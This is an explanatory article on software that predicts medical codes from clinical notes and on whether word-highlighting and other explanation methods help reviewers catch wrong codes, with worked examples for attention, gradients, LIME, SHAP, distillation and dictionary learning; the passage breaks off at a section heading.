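# Explanations for automated medical coding and whether they help people catch errors

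## Clinical codes, prediction models and the human check

Clinical coding turns the free text of a patient's record into standard labels for diagnoses and procedures. If a doctor writes "long-standing high blood pressure, on amlodipine", a coder enters I10, the label for essential hypertension in the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). Hospitals use these clinical codes to claim payment, and governments and researchers use them to count diseases. Software can now read the record and predict the codes. Because it makes mistakes, hospitals often ask a coder or clinician to review the predicted codes, and many developers explain each one, usually by highlighting words in the record.

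Such an explanation can describe the model accurately, convince its reader, and help the reader reject a wrong code. Researchers have mostly studied the first two and paid much less attention to the third. Good results on accuracy and persuasiveness do not show whether explanations help people catch errors.

### What the codes are for and who assigns them

The World Health Organization maintains the ICD, and most hospitals still use ICD-10 although an eleventh revision exists. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, a systematic review of 24 studies by Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee (2026), describes the system as a hierarchy. Chapters group diseases by organ system or cause, three-character categories name a condition, and further characters add detail such as the site in the body or the severity. Countries adapt the system, so a model trained on the American version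 may not transfer to the Thai or Australian one.

Hospitals care so much about single codes because payment depends on them. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sequence for an American inpatient in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*. The attending doctor writes a discharge summary, a coder reads the record and assigns ICD codes, and the hospital groups the relevant codes into a Diagnosis Related Group, which carries a fixed payment rate. The principal diagnosis usually affects the grouping most. An error can therefore cause the hospital to be paid too little or too much, and an authority may treat some errors as fraud. Gan and colleagues cite an estimate that coding errors and efforts to improve coding quality cost $25 billion a year in the United States.

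Who assigns clinical codes depends on the country. In the United States and the United Kingdom, coding is a profession with its own training. In Scandinavia, junior doctors usually assign the codes and medical secretaries check them, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025). Chomutare and colleagues suspect that this arrangement partly explains the poor quality of coding there. They report that Sweden's health authority found 22% of main diagnoses wrong in hospital cancer care, and that Norway's auditor general found up to 40% wrong for lung diseases in a selection of records from 2017. American physicians also enter many diagnosis codes themselves, for instance in emergency departments. A reviewer of predicted codes may therefore be a coding specialist who has never treated a patient, or a doctor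 who knows the patient but has little interest in coding rules.

### Why coders disagree

Two competent people often give the same text different codes. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), two rheumatologists independently coded the same 291 one-line diagnosis entries from outpatient letters at a hospital in Salford, England. They used SNOMED CT, a terminology that the British National Health Service has adopted for patient records. Their codes matched exactly for 73% of the entries. The figure was 82% for entries with a single diagnosis and 8% for the much smaller number with several.

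A panel of clinicians then agreed on the right answer for 102 of the lines. The two doctors matched the panel's answer exactly 78% of the time on average, and a commercial coding program matched it 62% of the time. Yet the panel rated nearly all of the doctors' codes, and 88% of the program's, as good or acceptable. Much of the disagreement was about detail, such as whether to use a narrow code or the broader one above it. Other codes were plainly wrong. In a line about a heart attack and narrowed coronary arteries, for example, the program interpreted the abbreviation "RAD" as reactive airway disease and added a code for it.

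Training reduces disagreement between coders. *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, which reports a trial of ICD-11, gives a kappa of 0.50 between two coders on the main condition after 40 hospital charts. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) It rose above 0.8 after the coders had trained further and discussed their differences. Coders also agree more when the text is short and simple. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses* found a kappa of at least 0.81 for 69 of 105 codes when two raters coded family doctors' brief diagnoses.

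The quality of the medical record limits how accurately anyone can code it. In *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026) compared the codes for 445 principal diagnoses at a Malaysian teaching hospital with codes that experts assigned without seeing the originals. The hospital's coders were right 76.4% of the time overall, 81.4% when the discharge summary was complete and about 40% when it was incomplete. Their education and years of service made no significant difference, but the study covered only four coders. Accuracy also varies widely between studies. A review of 32 British studies, cited by Gan and colleagues, found a median of 83.2% and a range from about 50% to 98%.

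To judge coding software, someone has to decide which codes were right. A wrong suggestion (a false positive) is a code that the model predicts but the record does not support. A missed code (a false negative) is one that the record supports but the model does not predict. Although both definitions depend on the record, most studies have to rely on the codes that a hospital assigned.

### Coding a finished encounter and forecasting the next one

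The phrase "diagnosis prediction" covers two tasks that need different kinds of checking. In coding, the model reads the notes from a completed visit and predicts which codes those notes support. In forecasting, the model uses the codes from a patient's earlier visits, sometimes with drugs and test results, to estimate which codes will appear at the next visit.

A reviewer can check a proposed code against the record of the finished encounter. If the software proposes pneumonia and highlights a line of the X-ray report, reading that line may be enough to confirm or reject the code in seconds. A clinician can't check a forecast of heart failure this way, because the next visit has not taken place. The explanation can show risk factors, such as earlier codes for hypertension or kidney disease, and the clinician can judge whether the forecast is reasonable, but not yet whether it is correct.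 A finding that explanations help with forecasts is therefore weak evidence that they help with coding, and vice versa.

### One decision per code

The standard coding model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every code in its list. For a note x and a code j, it computes a probability p_j(x) and predicts the code if p_j(x) is at least a threshold t. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a model gives hypertension a probability of 0.93, acute kidney injury 0.48 and pneumonia 0.31. The model then suggests hypertension and acute kidney injury. Acute kidney injury is a wrong suggestion if the note does not support it, and pneumonia is a missed code if the note does support it. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would add pneumonia, but it would also produce more wrong suggestions elsewhere.

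Developers usually choose one threshold for all codes. Gan and colleagues criticise this practice because codes differ in how common they are and in how serious an error is. They also point out that in real coding, codes have an order and depend on one another. American guidelines, for instance, require the coder to list an underlying disease before its manifestation. Deciding on each code independently does not capture this.

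Papers on automated coding often report precision, the share of suggested codes that are correct; recall, the share of correct codes that the model suggests; and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all codes, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each code, so a code with a dozen cases counts as much as a common one like hypertension.

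Large language models generate text, so they can write out the codes directly instead of producing a list of probabilities. Used this way, they have no threshold to adjust, and any code they miss is absent from the output.

### The MIMIC records

Most published results come from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a collection of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Accredited researchers can access it. *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 52,723 documents with 8,929 different codes in the version of MIMIC-III it uses, and 122,304 documents with 16,155 codes in the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV. Other public collections are much smaller. Gan and colleagues mention two with about 1,000 admissions each.

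MIMIC is a hard test because its patients were in intensive care or came in as emergencies, and more than half of the MIMIC-IV admissions have at least six different three-character diagnosis codes. Some researchers make the task easier by keeping only the 50 most frequent codes. Gan and colleagues show that in MIMIC-III those 50 codes account for 34% of all code assignments, and that no admission has all its codes among them.

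The benchmark is also a noisy test. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that MIMIC-IV contains only discharge summaries, while the hospital's coders also used other notes. Many recorded codes therefore have no support in the text the model reads, but the model is still penalized for missing them. Del-Pinto and colleagues also cite work showing that MIMIC-III lacks many codes it should have, so a model that correctly suggests one of them is marked wrong.

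### How accurate the systems are

*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer methods on the same data. The best conventional model was PLM-ICD, which scores every code separately. On MIMIC-IV, with all codes that had at least ten training examples, its precision was 62.4% and its recall was 57.0%. Judged against the hospital's own codes, about 38 of every 100 suggestions were wrong, and the model missed 43 of every 100 codes. Its micro-F1 was 59.6 but its macro-F1 was only 23.7, which means it did badly on most of the rarer codes.

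Small language models from the Qwen family performed very poorly when Wang and colleagues only prompted them, with a micro-F1 of 3.0 at best. After training on coded notes and then with a reward for correct sets of codes, the larger of the two models reached 58.7. Cheng and colleagues reached a micro-F1 of up to 59.5 for diagnosis codes by training a model to write short identifiers that group clinically related codes. Their macro-F1 was 12.2, but it is not comparable with that of Wang and colleagues because Cheng and colleagues kept even the rarest codes in the test.

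Scores are higher on other data. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that training raised the F1 of Llama 3-70B, a larger open model, from 0.180 to 0.704 for exact ICD-10 codes. The notes were synthetic, however, and probably cleaner than real ones. In a study of 500 emergency visits, nine language models looked up similar past cases before choosing the primary diagnosis code. Evaluators who did not know where the codes came from often preferred the models' choice to the physician's, according to AJMC's *Simple Retrieval Step Boosts AI Accuracy in Assigning ICD Codes* (2025). Choosing one primary diagnosis code for a short visit is far easier than assigning the full set of codes for a stay in intensive care.

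None of the MIMIC scores above comes from a leading commercial model. Wang and colleagues say that larger or closed models may behave differently, so these scores don't establish the best performance possible in 2026.

The comparison with human coders is also rough. Gan and colleagues scored PLM-ICD by dividing the number of codes that were both predicted and recorded by the number that appeared in either set. The model scored 42% to 47%, which they compared with a median accuracy of 83.2% for human coders in British studies. But those studies used several definitions of accuracy, mostly looked at shorter codes, and covered different patients. The gap is wider for complete records: none of six models got the full set of codes exactly right in more than 1.1% of MIMIC admissions, whereas coders in one small British study did so in 54% of their cases. Even allowing for the noise in MIMIC, a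 hospital using such a model to code similar patients would need someone to correct almost every record.

Few of these systems have been tried in a hospital. Tangudomkit and colleagues classify 21 of the 24 studies they reviewed as pure research and the other three as pilots. By their scoring, only 11 of the 24 describe any method of explanation.

### Where the reviewer comes in

Hospitals can place the human check at different points. In the most common design for coding assistants, the reviewer sees every suggestion before it enters the record. For example, the Scandinavian tool that Chomutare and colleagues tested lists five to seven codes for each note, and the user selects from them. This gives the reviewer a chance to reject every wrong suggestion, but the list doesn't include the codes that the tool missed. To find those, the reviewer has to read the record independently, which is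 the work the tool was supposed to save.

A hospital can also have people check only flagged cases. Gan and colleagues outline a version in which the system assigns codes automatically when its confidence is high and passes the uncertain cases to a person. This saves more time, but nobody reviews the mistakes the system makes with high confidence. Much also depends on how accurate the flags are. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes a Korean system that uses rules and no prediction model. It flagged 576 of 17,138 items, and coders confirmed 50 of those as errors, so they dismissed about ten false alarms for each real error.

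The third possibility is an audit after coding is complete. *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* names audits and real-time assistance as the two major uses of coding software. An audit model compares its predictions with the codes a person assigned and can point out a code the person left out. Audits without such models are routine and can be large. *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* describes a Greek audit of 133,922 cases that changed the payment group in 6.7% of them.

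An explanation serves a different purpose in each arrangement. For a listed suggestion, it should help the reviewer decide quickly. For a flagged case, the reviewer already has a reason for doubt. In an audit, the explanation has to persuade a coder to reopen finished work and reconsider their own earlier decision.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and trust calibration

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's prediction. An explanation that highlights the words that moved the probability is faithful, even if those words are a poor reason for the code. One way researchers test faithfulness is to delete the highlighted words and run the model again. A model's design does not guarantee faithful explanations. Many coding models contain an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to words, but Tangudomkit and colleagues note that researchers still dispute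 whether the weights show how the model reached its decision.

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, or how closely it matches the evidence they would mark themselves. Measuring it doesn't require access to the model.

A reviewer's trust is well calibrated when they rely on correct predictions and not on wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong prediction that the reviewer could have rejected. Reviewers can also reject correct suggestions, which also loses the hospital money and data.

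An explanation can be faithful and plausible without helping a reviewer catch an error. Suppose that a model suggests a code for pneumonia because the word "pneumonia" appears in the sentence "no evidence of pneumonia on chest X-ray", and that the software highlights only this word. The highlight is faithful, and at a glance it is also plausible, since a code for pneumonia should rest on a mention of pneumonia. A hurried reviewer accepts the incorrect code. Highlighting the whole sentence would have been less exact about what the model used, but more useful to the reviewer because it would have included the words "no evidence of".

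Suppose a model has learned to suggest type 2 diabetes whenever a note follows the diabetes clinic's template, but the software highlights "metformin", a diabetes drug, because the word looks relevant. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the model based its suggestion on the template. This does no harm as long as the patients do have diabetes. But if a note in that template describes a patient who takes metformin for another condition, the highlight makes the wrong code look justified. A faithful explanation would have highlighted the template's heading, and most reviewers would have found that odd and looked further.

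### An example with 100 suggestions

Counting a reviewer's decisions shows whether explanations help with checking. In an invented example, a model makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong. The reviewer handles them once without explanations and once with them, under otherwise identical conditions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
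| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| All suggestions accepted | 86 | 93 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 85 |

With explanations, the reviewer accepts more codes, both right and wrong, and total acceptance rises from 86 to 93. A hospital that tracked only this number would correctly conclude that the explanations had increased trust in the tool. But while the reviewer now rejects only one right code instead of four, they also catch only six errors instead of ten. Correct decisions, meaning right codes accepted plus wrong codes rejected, therefore fall from 86 to 85.

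Without explanations, the reviewer accepted 95% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer accepted about 99% and 70%. The reviewer became worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but made only one fewer correct decision in total because most suggestions were right. With a more accurate model, explanations could even increase the total while the reviewer caught fewer errors.

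In this example, the explanations led people to keep three more right codes but also to accept four more wrong ones. They are still worth using if losing a right code is more than one and a third times as bad as accepting a wrong one. A hospital worried about lost revenue may see it that way, but an insurer, or a researcher who needs clean data on a rare disease, probably will not.

To fill in such a table, researchers need to know which suggestions were right and observe what reviewers did with and without explanations. Asking reviewers whether they liked the highlights provides neither. The table also leaves out missed codes. If the model had the 57% recall that Wang and colleagues measured for PLM-ICD, it would miss about 60 codes in addition to making its 80 right suggestions, and the reviewer would have no explanation for any of the missed codes.

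## Explanations computed from the prediction model

Most software that explains a predicted code scores each word for its estimated influence on the prediction and highlights the words with the highest scores. These scores, called attributions, look the same when highlighted on screen, but their meaning depends on how they were calculated. An attention weight measures how much a position in the note counted when the model combined evidence for a code. A gradient measures how the probability would respond to a slight change in the input. LIME and KernelSHAP delete words and record how the probability changes. A few researchers have instead explained predictions using a simpler model, similar patients, or concepts they found inside the network.

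### Label-wise attention

Label-wise attention gives each code its own set of weights over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a note. In medical coding it goes back to CAML, a model that Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) described in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. They assumed that the evidence for a code is in short snippets anywhere in the discharge summary, and that different codes depend on different snippets. Their summaries from MIMIC-III averaged 1,485 tokens and about 16 codes. A standard convolutional network condenses such a document into one vector (a list of numbers) and uses it for every code, which loses the connection between a code and its snippet. CAML builds a separate vector for each code in four steps.

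First, the model turns the text into token vectors. Each word starts as a list of 100 numbers, and a filter slides over the note, combining ten neighbouring words at a time. This produces a vector h_n for each position n, describing a short stretch of text around n.

Second, the model scores every position for code j. It has learned a vector u_j for this code, and the score is the product u_j · h_n. A softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

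α_jn = exp(u_j · h_n) / Σ_m exp(u_j · h_m)

Suppose a note contained only the words "the", "hypertension" and "denies", and their scores for I10 (essential hypertension) were 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. The exponentials are about 5, 3 and 2, so the weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

Third, the model uses these weights to average the token vectors into a document vector for the code:

v_j = Σ_n α_jn h_n

Fourth, it calculates the probability of the code from this vector:

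p_j = σ(β_j · v_j + b_j)

Here β_j and b_j are also learned values for code j, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To explain a code, the software finds the position with the largest attention weight and displays the words around it. For code 934.1, a foreign body in the main bronchus, CAML's snippet came from a passage about a bronchoscopy that had shown a large mucus plug. This explanation takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates the weights to make its prediction. CAML was also more accurate than a convolutional network without attention, with a micro-F1 of 0.539 against 0.419 on the full set of MIMIC-III codes.

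The formulas also reveal a weakness. Substituting the third step into the fourth gives

β_j · v_j = Σ_n α_jn (β_j · h_n)

Each position therefore contributes its attention weight multiplied by a second number, β_j · h_n, but the highlight shows only the weight. If the second number is close to zero, a heavily weighted word adds almost nothing to the probability. If it is negative, the word lowers the code's probability, yet the software highlights it as support.

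An explanation also can't include text that never reached the model. Mullenbach and colleagues cut every document to 2,500 tokens and removed tokens without letters. As a result, a snippet from a simpler comparison model in their paper includes "ef of seen on recent echo", without the number for the ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps. A coder who wanted to confirm heart failure would have to look up that number in the original note.

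### From CAML to PLM-ICD

Later models kept this design and mainly changed how they produce the token vectors. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for three of them. LAAT replaced CAML's filter with a recurrent network that processes the note forwards and backwards. It also added a matrix W and a nonlinear function to the score, which became u_j · tanh(W h_n). PLM-ICD kept LAAT's attention layer but took its token vectors from a transformer, a type of language model, pretrained on biomedical and clinical text.

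In CAML, the vector at "pneumonia" can contain information from only about ten words. In LAAT and PLM-ICD, it can also contain information from much further away. A highlight on "pneumonia" in these two models shows that the model gave that word's vector a large weight, but the information in the vector may have come from a sentence elsewhere in the note.

Hierarchical attention lets the software highlight key sentences as well as key words. Li and colleagues explain that the Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Network (HLAN) does this by calculating one set of weights for words and another for sentences, separately for each code. Highlighting sentences could help with a line such as "no evidence of pneumonia". *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding* (2022) applied the hierarchical approach to transformers.

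In *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text*, Hu and Teng (2021) gave CAML a much wider layer of filters and argued that each filter responds to one kind of informative snippet. For example, "endotracheal intubation" is strong evidence for the code for inserting a breathing tube but little evidence for other codes. If a filter does correspond to such a phrase, a developer can describe what that part of the network detects. Hu and Teng worked with only the 50 most frequent codes, and a model for thousands of codes would need far more filters.

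These designs are several years old, but PLM-ICD was still the best conventional model in the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues. Some researchers run it with a different attention layer because the original can become numerically unstable. Large language models that write out codes as text have no vector u_j for each code, so they have no label-wise weights to display. Their explanations have mostly been quotations and written reasons.

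### Gradients

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) write in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that most earlier studies of explainable coding used attention weights as the explanation without comparing them with alternatives. They tested attention against methods from other areas of machine learning, including several that use gradients.

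A gradient is a slope. For each number in a token's input vector, it gives the rate at which the output for a code would change if that number changed slightly. The software obtains the gradients through backpropagation, the same backward calculation that developers use to train the network. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, describe the simplest version, which uses only the size of the slope, and a refinement known as input times gradient:

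X_n ⊙ ∂f_j/∂X_n

X_n is the input vector of token n, f_j is the model's output for code j, and ⊙ denotes element-by-element multiplication. The products estimate how much the output would fall if the token's vector were all zeros.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the input, which is often wrong. For example, when a probability is already close to 1, the curve is nearly flat, so even a decisive word can have a small gradient. Integrated gradients, which Jin and colleagues also describe, address this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline, often all zeros, to the real input.

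Input times gradient takes one backward calculation per code explained, so it is practical for the roughly 15 suggestions on a typical note. Integrated gradients repe

s that calculation at many points along the path from a baseline input to the actual note. Both methods measure how sensitive the prediction is to each token.

The products for each token must then be combined into a single score. Adding them can give a negative score, which marks a token that lowers the probability. Edin and colleagues instead took the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never negative, so a reviewer can see that a token mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the probability.

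### AttInGrad

Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and input times gradient often disagreed about the most important tokens. Each was frequently unreliable, but they rarely failed in the same places. Their method, AttInGrad, therefore multiplies the two scores:

AttInGrad_jn = α_jn × ‖X_n ⊙ ∂f_j/∂X_n‖

A token gets a high score only if the model gave it weight and the output is sensitive to it. In the three-word example, suppose the patient denies having hypertension and the model wrongly suggests I10.

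| Word | Attention | Gradient score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| hypertension | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| denies | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

Attention alone ranks "the" first, which is useless to a reviewer. Multiplying attention by the gradient score moves "the" to last place, because its gradient score is so low, and puts "hypertension" first. The explanation looks much more sensible, but the code is still wrong. The word "denies" would reveal the mistake, but it scores less than a third as high as "hypertension".

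The reviewer sees "denies" highlighted only if its score reaches the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.10, the software marks only "hypertension", and the wrong suggestion looks well supported. With a cut-off of 0.06, it marks both words. If no word reaches the cut-off, the reviewer gets no explanation. Edin and colleagues chose the cut-off that best matched evidence spans marked by professional coders. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), who used AttInGrad in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, also set theirs on separate validation data. But coders mark evidence only for the codes they assign, so their annotations contain no examples of what a reviewer needs to see next to a wrong code. A cut-off chosen this way may therefore suit right suggestions better than wrong ones.

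AttInGrad takes little more computation than input times gradient. Its scores are harder to interpret, though. Only their ranking is very informative, because a score of 0.27, for example, is neither a share of attention nor a change in probability. In tests by Edin and colleagues, AttInGrad matched the coders' evidence better than attention or gradients alone.

Multiplying attention by a gradient has remained popular, but not always in this form. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. This version keeps the sign, so a word like "denies" could receive a negative score and be highlighted in a different colour. The paper applies the method to classifying abstracts of medical papers, not to clinical coding.

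### Training the model for better explanations

If a model relies on irrelevant words, a more faithful explanation method will only show this more clearly. Edin and colleagues therefore also ran three separate experiments in which they changed how they trained PLM-ICD, to try to make it rely less on such words.

One version penalised large gradients, so that small changes in the input would have less effect. Another added noise to the token vectors during training, chosen to disrupt the model's predictions as much as possible, and trained the model to predict the right codes anyway. In the third, token masking, the developers searched for a small part of the input that led to the same predictions, hid the rest (about 90%), and trained the model to give similar answers with and without the hidden part. All three methods add computation during training but not when generating an explanation.

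Other researchers have trained the attention weights directly on evidence that coders marked, so the model learns both to predict the right codes and to put its attention on the marked words. These annotations are expensive. Edin and colleagues had only 181 annotated summaries for training, and each new code system or version needs new annotations.

Li and colleagues replaced most of this human work in 2025. They had a large language model, Gemini, mark the supporting passages in about 122,000 MIMIC-IV summaries, and used these marks to train smaller models. In one design, they added a penalty for attention that departed from the marked passages:

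total loss = coding loss + rationale loss

This makes the highlights look more like human evidence, so it improves plausibility almost by design. It may improve faithfulness less. In the CAML formula, a position's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by β_j · h_n, and the penalty acts directly only on the weight. Since the vector at a marked word can contain information from the rest of the note, the model could attend to "metformin", as the penalty encourages, and still base its prediction on the heading of the diabetes clinic's template.

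### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP run the model many times and need no access to its internals, so they also work with commercial software that reports a probability for each code.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of a note, each with different words removed at random. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability the model assigns to the code. It then fits a linear formula that predicts these probabilities from the words present in each copy, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. A word's coefficient in this formula is its attribution. The formula holds only for this note and close variations of it.

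KernelSHAP follows much the same procedure but weights the copies so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in probability when the word is added to the text, across all possible orders of adding the words.

For example, suppose a text contains only the words "denies" and "hypertension". The model gives I10 a probability of 0.05 with neither word, 0.85 with "hypertension" alone, 0.05 with "denies" alone and 0.45 with both. Adding "hypertension" first raises the probability by 0.80, and adding it after "denies" raises it by 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.60. Adding "denies" first changes nothing, and adding it after "hypertension" lowers the probability by 0.40, so its Shapley value is −0.20. The two values sum to 0.40, the difference in probability between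 the full text and no text.

The model gives the code a probability of 0.45, above the threshold of 0.40, so it wrongly suggests the code. But the explanation now includes a useful warning, because "denies" has a negative score. A reviewer would see it only if the software displayed negative scores, and many highlighting schemes show only the strongest support. The scores also have a clear meaning, since each one estimates how much a word raised or lowered the probability.

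Exact Shapley values take too much computation for a 1,500-word note because each additional word doubles the number of possible combinations, so the software relies on a sample. The 2026 framework for medical abstracts used 1,000 altered copies of each text for both methods, well above the default settings, because the scores were otherwise too unstable. Discharge summaries are usually much longer than abstracts. With 1,000 copies of a 1,500-word note, the linear formula has more unknown coefficients than observations. Developers can score whole sentences instead or force most coefficients to zero, but both options lose detail.

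Computation time also grows with the number of codes to explain. If a model needs a tenth of a second per note, processing 1,000 copies one by one takes 100 seconds. Repeating this separately for 16 suggested codes takes about 27 minutes, and for all 8,922 codes in MIMIC-III more than ten days. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) consider the computation impractical for medical coding for this reason.

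That judgment is a little too broad. One run of a standard coding model gives the probabilities for all codes, so a developer can reuse the same 1,000 copies and repeat only the linear fit for each code. A reviewer also needs explanations for only the codes on the list. Edin and colleagues did include both methods in their study, whose main test set had 61 summaries. Still, 100 seconds per note is a long wait for someone who wants to check a code in a few seconds, and a busy hospital would need a lot of computing power to prepare the explanations in advance.

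The altered copies are also not real clinical notes. A summary with half its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output on it may be a poor guide to how it handles normal notes. *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2022) cites work showing that developers can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on altered ones. LIME or SHAP will then produce an explanation that looks harmless.

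### A simpler student model

Wood-Doughty and colleagues avoided using altered notes by training simpler models to imitate the original one. In this technique, called distillation, the original model is the teacher and the imitations are students. They ran the teacher on ordinary discharge summaries, saved its probability for every code, and trained the students to reproduce these probabilities. They did not train the students on the codes the hospital had assigned, because the students were meant to copy the teacher, including its mistakes.

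Each code has its own student, a linear formula based on word counts:

log p_j ≈ a_j + Σ_w c_w w_jw

Here c_w is the number of times word w occurs in the note and w_jw is its learned weight for code j. To explain a prediction, the software averages these weights over short runs of consecutive words and shows the run with the highest average.

A student has about 50,000 weights and trains in minutes on one ordinary processor. At three minutes each, training students for all 8,922 codes would take almost 19 days on a single processor, but the students are independent and can train in parallel. After training, an explanation needs only a quick calculation. The method also works for teachers that don't produce explanations of their own.

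Unlike LIME, which fits a new formula for every note, distillation gives one formula per code that applies to all notes. A hospital could inspect the formulas before using the software. If the heading of the diabetes clinic's template had a large weight for type 2 diabetes, someone reading the weights might notice it before any coder had to review a wrong suggestion.

But counting words ignores their order. "Hypertension" has the same weight in "has hypertension" and "denies hypertension", and "denies" has the same weight for I10 whatever the patient denies. If a teacher model handles negation well, its student can't copy that. Many of the cases in which a reviewer needs help depend on this kind of context.

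An earlier version of the work, *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021), suggested that users check whether the student and the teacher agree about a prediction before relying on its explanation. This was partly a reply to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who objects to explanations produced after the fact because nobody can be sure that they are faithful. Wood-Doughty and colleagues accept that no such explanation is perfectly faithful, but argue that measuring the agreement lets users decide whether it is good enough.

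However, a student can match the teacher's probabilities while relying on different words. If "metformin" and "diabetic diet" usually appear in the same notes, the teacher may use one and the student the other. The training method makes this more likely because it penalises nonzero weights, and so tends to keep only one of several words that occur together. The safeguard can identify some bad explanations, but a student that passes may still highlight words the teacher did not use.

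### Prototype patients

A prototype model explains a code by comparing the patient with a typical case. For each code it stores a vector c_j that represents such a case, and it predicts the code if the new patient's vector v_j is close enough. In a simple version, the probability is

p_j = σ(b_j − ‖v_j − c_j‖²)

so it rises as the distance shrinks. The software can then find the earlier patients closest to the prototype and display one of them. Li and colleagues mention a 2022 study by van Aken and colleagues that examined whether such prototypical patients, along with highlighted words, helped people make decisions.

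Developers have to train the model with the comparison built in from the start. Each prediction then needs only a distance calculation, but the software must keep earlier cases that reviewers are allowed to see. Those cases come from other people's medical records, so privacy rules may limit where a hospital can use the method.

A similar patient's case may help a doctor judge a forecast, but it is less useful for coding. That patient's pneumonia doesn't establish that the current patient's record supports the code, and the earlier code may have been wrong. The reviewer still has to find the evidence in the current note.

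### Dictionary learning

Attention sometimes highlights a word that makes no medical sense. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the attention layer highlights "and" for a postoperative wound infection code. A reviewer would probably dismiss this as an error, but Wu and colleagues suspected that the vector at "and" contained information about the wound, and they used dictionary learning to look for it.

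The difficulty is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each number in a token vector therefore takes part in several unrelated concepts, and looking at the numbers one at a time reveals little. Dictionary learning tries to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few recognisable parts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that Wu and colleagues trained on the token vectors from a version of PLM-ICD's language model. For a token vector h, it computes feature strengths f_i and reconstructs the vector from them:

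f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and d_i is the direction in the vector space that belongs to feature i. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature strengths:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The penalty keeps most features at zero for each token, so each active feature is more likely to represent a single concept. For example, one of the thousands of features was active only for words related to depression.

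The features come without names. To find out what feature i means, Wu and colleagues collected the tokens that activated it most strongly. They also subtracted f_i d_i from the token vector, reran the rest of the model, and recorded which codes lost the most probability. These lists of tokens and codes form the dictionary. When the model predicts a new code, the software uses attention to select the important words and looks up the features active at each one. In one case, it found a feature connected with the failure of a wound to heal at the word "and".

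The dictionary comes from intervening in the model, so it is better evidence of what the model uses than attention alone. Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse. They set single features to a very high value in an otherwise blank input, which made the model predict particular groups of codes. The dictionary's features connected 91% of the stop words (such as "and" or "the") that attention had highlighted to the predicted code. Developers do most of the work at the beginning, when they train the autoencoder and test its features on thousands of notes. Looking up the features for a new prediction takes little computation.

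The dictionary is incomplete. Wu and colleagues report that the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors imperfectly, that some features never activate, and that some concepts in the model have no feature. They examined only the last layer of the language model. Many features seem to represent broad topics, whereas ICD codes can differ in one small detail. Many features are also hard to interpret. A physician and a medical trainee who tried to pick out the one unrelated word among five succeeded only about half the time. *DILA* (2024) also combines a dictionary with label attention for medical coding.

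The method is more useful to a developer investigating a strange prediction than to a coder checking one. It can show that the vector at "and" represents a wound problem, but that information must have come from other words in the note, which the dictionary doesn't identify. To accept or reject the code, the coder needs the sentence that describes the wound.

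## Evidence quotations and written reasons from language models

A large language model can quote the sentence about the wound and add a reason in plain English. A coder can read both without knowing about attention weights or gradients. The value of the quotation and reason depends partly on when the model produced them.

### Justifying a code or finding the evidence first

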